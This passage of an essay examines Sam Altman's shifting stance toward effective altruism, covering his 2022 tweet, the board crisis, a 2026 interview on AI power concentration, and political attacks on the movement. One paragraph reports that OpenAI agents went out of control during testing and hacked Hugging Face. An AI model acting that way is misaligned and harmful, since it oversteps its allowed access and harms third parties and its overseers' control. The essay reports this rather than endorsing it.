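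The missing date matters because if Altman had called EA "incredibly flawed" in October 2023, while he was trying to get Toner off the board, it would have suggested that he objected to her connections to EA as well as to her paper. It would also have suggested that she and McCauley had reason to feel under attack. Readers of the Journal article could easily have taken the remark that way.

The known events of the year between the tweet and Altman's dismissal don't look much like a feud over EA. Toner and McCauley went on working with Altman after the tweet. Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, repeatedly warned him that effective altruists had "taken over" the company, and Altman deflected the warnings, according to TBPN Digest. Toner's published reasons for dismissing him don't include anything he said about the movement.

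## Altman and effective altruism from 2024 to 2026

After November 2023, Toner and McCauley were no longer on Altman's board and he could have criticised effective altruism freely, but he doesn't seem to have done so. No statement from 2024 to 2026 in which he names the movement has turned up, so there is no direct evidence that the board crisis changed his view of it. He gives many interviews, and a passing remark could easily have escaped notice, though a sustained campaign against EA would have been hard to miss.

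Altman has said far more about AI safety and people who predict disaster than about effective altruism (EA). Those remarks are poor evidence of his view of EA, because many people outside the movement also fear AI, and Altman shares some of that fear.

Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had once worried AI would concentrate influence in a few corporations, but now thought its widespread use had "up-leveled" billions of people, though he allowed that this could change (Fortune, September 2025). In May 2026 he disagreed with Anthropic about jobs. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale, and the same week Altman called a jobs apocalypse unlikely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

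### The August 2026 interview

Altman made his sharpest remarks in a podcast interview with David Senra, released on 23 August 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) confirms. According to a Chinese report, Altman said that people who predict catastrophe and would leave the strongest models to a few companies hold an "anti-human" position.

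The word "anti-human" doesn't appear in Altman's published English quotations. The AI Corner, a newsletter that went through the whole interview, uses it in its own description of two outcomes Altman fears: people losing control of AI, and a few people or companies gaining too much power through it. The closest English quotation is his promise that OpenAI won't gradually hand control to an AI model "because we don't trust or like people", which a translator could plausibly have turned into "anti-human". Altman may also have used the word in a passage that nobody has quoted, but until someone finds it in the recording, it is safer to treat the word as a paraphrase.

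Altman's confirmed words are harsh. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him on people in AI who offer cures and cheap goods if everyone else gives up autonomy and power "in the name of safety". He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and parodied it as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts", in return for which the peasants stop complaining and let the givers make all the decisions. The transcripts differ on whether the givers promise to be "benevolent dictators" (The AI Corner) or "better than dictators" (The New World). The phrases sound alike, but "benevolent dictators" makes much more sense.

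According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman worries that AI could escape human control, and also that fear of this could lead to a different disaster. Someone who believes that one bad model could kill everybody will want very few people to have such models. Those few people then hold enormous power, even if the fear was mistaken. Altman described people "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety.

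This is a serious argument, but it leaves out what anyone should do about a model that really is too dangerous to share. The argument also applies to OpenAI. The company had released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Anthropic had released none, but SiliconANGLE points out that OpenAI kept its most powerful models closed. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* goes further and describes Altman as opposing government regulation of AI altogether, but he doesn't say this in any of the quotations it gives.

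Altman named no company or executive, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* notes, but many people assumed he meant Anthropic. SiliconANGLE thought he was "almost certainly" referring to Dario Amodei. The New World links the remark to a post Amodei had written the week before. If Altman was answering that post, he was unfair to it, because Amodei had called the promise to cure cancer a cliché that most people found deceptive, and his remedy was to actually cure it. Altman had suggested a year earlier that AI might work out how to cure cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power.

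In the November 2022 tweet, Altman criticised EA by name for how it behaved as a movement, but the words people quote contain no argument. In the 2026 interview, he argued about who should hold power over AI without naming anyone, and his complaint would apply equally to a company whose staff had never heard of EA. He was also more mocking in the interview. An engineer might use the tweet's phrase "very weird emergent behavior" to describe a malfunctioning system, whereas "dear peasants" was mockery, probably aimed at OpenAI's chief competitor.

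Altman's disagreement with people in EA over sharing AI predates the board crisis; Open Philanthropy noted it in 2017. So the August interview looks more like a return to an old disagreement than the result of a grudge over his dismissal.

Eleven days later Altman sounded much closer to the people he had mocked. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone out of control during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published on 3 September, he said "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on safety and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) to set OpenAI's pace from then on. In mid-September he said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

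By early October Altman was stressing the benefits of AI again. He told Politico that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). He also still saw a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

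These statements can be reconciled. A person can want to slow down for a dangerous model, accept some fraud and lost jobs in exchange for a useful one, and object to a few companies deciding everything. Altman's position on acceptable harms could be close to EA's or very far from it, depending on what he counts as "some bad things", which is unclear from the quotation. Cheaper medicine might make up for a wave of scams, but nothing makes up for human extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

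### Two readings of Altman's motives

People who follow OpenAI also disagree about whether Altman's earlier friendliness towards EA was sincere. On a cynical reading, he saw the movement early on as a threat because its members might convince the public that building AGI was shameful, like working for a tobacco company. So he used EA's language, took Open Philanthropy's money and hired prominent safety researchers. Once ChatGPT had made OpenAI much more powerful than EA, he no longer needed the movement and began to distance himself from it.

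The main reply is that Altman's early warnings about AI are hard to see as a manoeuvre on behalf of OpenAI, because the company didn't exist yet. He published his warning about superhuman AI in February 2015, when he had no AI lab to protect. This was ten months before OpenAI's public launch and possibly before anybody had thought of founding it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes another line from that period, in which he speculated that if humans were no longer the fittest species, "we may go away".

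The reply rebuts only the strongest cynical reading, that Altman never feared AI at all. He could have sincerely feared AI and still treated EA as a problem to manage. He may also have had a simpler motive, ambition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer told Altman that OpenAI's early history looked to him like "an incredibly ambitious young man" positioning himself to build a transformative technology. An ambitious founder of a young nonprofit would probably take $30 million from almost any respectable donor, whatever he thought of the donor's philosophy.

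Some known facts fit the cynical reading badly. Altman accepted Karnofsky as a director and later welcomed Toner, and OpenAI's directors could fire him. A careful schemer trying to tame critics by giving them a seat, as organisations sometimes do, would have offered one without a vote. The tweet also came slightly too early for this reading, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. A defender of the reading could answer that FTX's collapse had just made EA much weaker, so Altman didn't have to wait for OpenAI to grow.

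His public statements from before 2022 can't settle the question, because he would have said much the same things whether he was frightened or scheming. Private messages from the time of the grant would be far better evidence. The cynical reading would become much stronger if Altman told colleagues that the money would keep critics quiet, and would weaken almost as much if he mostly discussed what safety research it could pay for. It would also help to know how he treated safety when it was expensive and EA had no power over him, such as whether safety researchers' share of OpenAI's computing power rose or fell after Toner and McCauley left the board.

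If Altman had talked about extinction only to please EA, he would probably have stopped once he no longer needed it. Yet he signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success. The heads of most of the largest technology companies dismiss or play down such risks, so a chief executive can do well without mentioning them. But by 2023 Altman had other audiences who might reward a show of concern, including governments that were deciding how to regulate him, and he has at times played down the danger since. Overall, the evidence suggests that he has some real fear of AI, but it reveals much less about whether he ever cared for EA.

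### Effective altruism as a political target

In September 2026 effective altruism (EA) gained more powerful critics than Altman. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes several attacks by Trump officials. The US Department of War tweeted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", apparently a jibe at its concern for animals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said groups tied to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

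Forlini attributes the attacks mainly to the administration's wish to avoid regulating AI. Officials feared that they would lose ground to China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI companies had lifted. Many people in EA work on safety at the leading labs, so discrediting the movement was a way to discredit worry about AI in general.

The campaign doesn't seem to have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not have caused this, because the heads of the labs were issuing their own alarming warnings at the time. But most Americans share the worry, so it isn't confined to one small movement.

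An AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), describes Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now denies any link to the movement. He may well not consider himself a member, but denying any link is harder to defend, since he once advised Open Philanthropy and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic.

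People in the movement mostly answered that their critics had misunderstood it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpret them in good faith. This was milder than Altman's word "weird", and Robinson proposed explaining the ideas better. He also said that for many years global health and development had received much more money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if that sometimes meant nobody told its story.

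Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, made the fullest case for the movement. In 2017 she booked a flight from west Africa to California for its conference. She cited GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives saved and the movement's early funding of campaigns to build more housing. She thinks people who believe AI is more than 50 percent likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority even within AI safety, which she sees becoming a separate movement. Based on many conversations, she suspects that more of them believe in a smaller risk and exaggerate their certainty to make people act.

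Her list of achievements is impressive, but it doesn't address officials' objections to EA's influence on AI policy. Her point about the minority is more useful but still limited, because a 10 percent chance of extinction would also justify strict regulation, which the administration would presumably dislike just as much.

Altman's phrase "incredibly flawed movement" would have suited the officials well. The AFP article repeats insults from the New York Post and the Daily Caller and recalls the damage FTX did to EA, but it doesn't quote Altman's phrase, and no attack from 2026 that uses it has turned up. Quoting him would have been awkward for the officials because Forlini names him, along with Amodei, among the industry leaders who warned loudly about AI in September, shortly before Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown.
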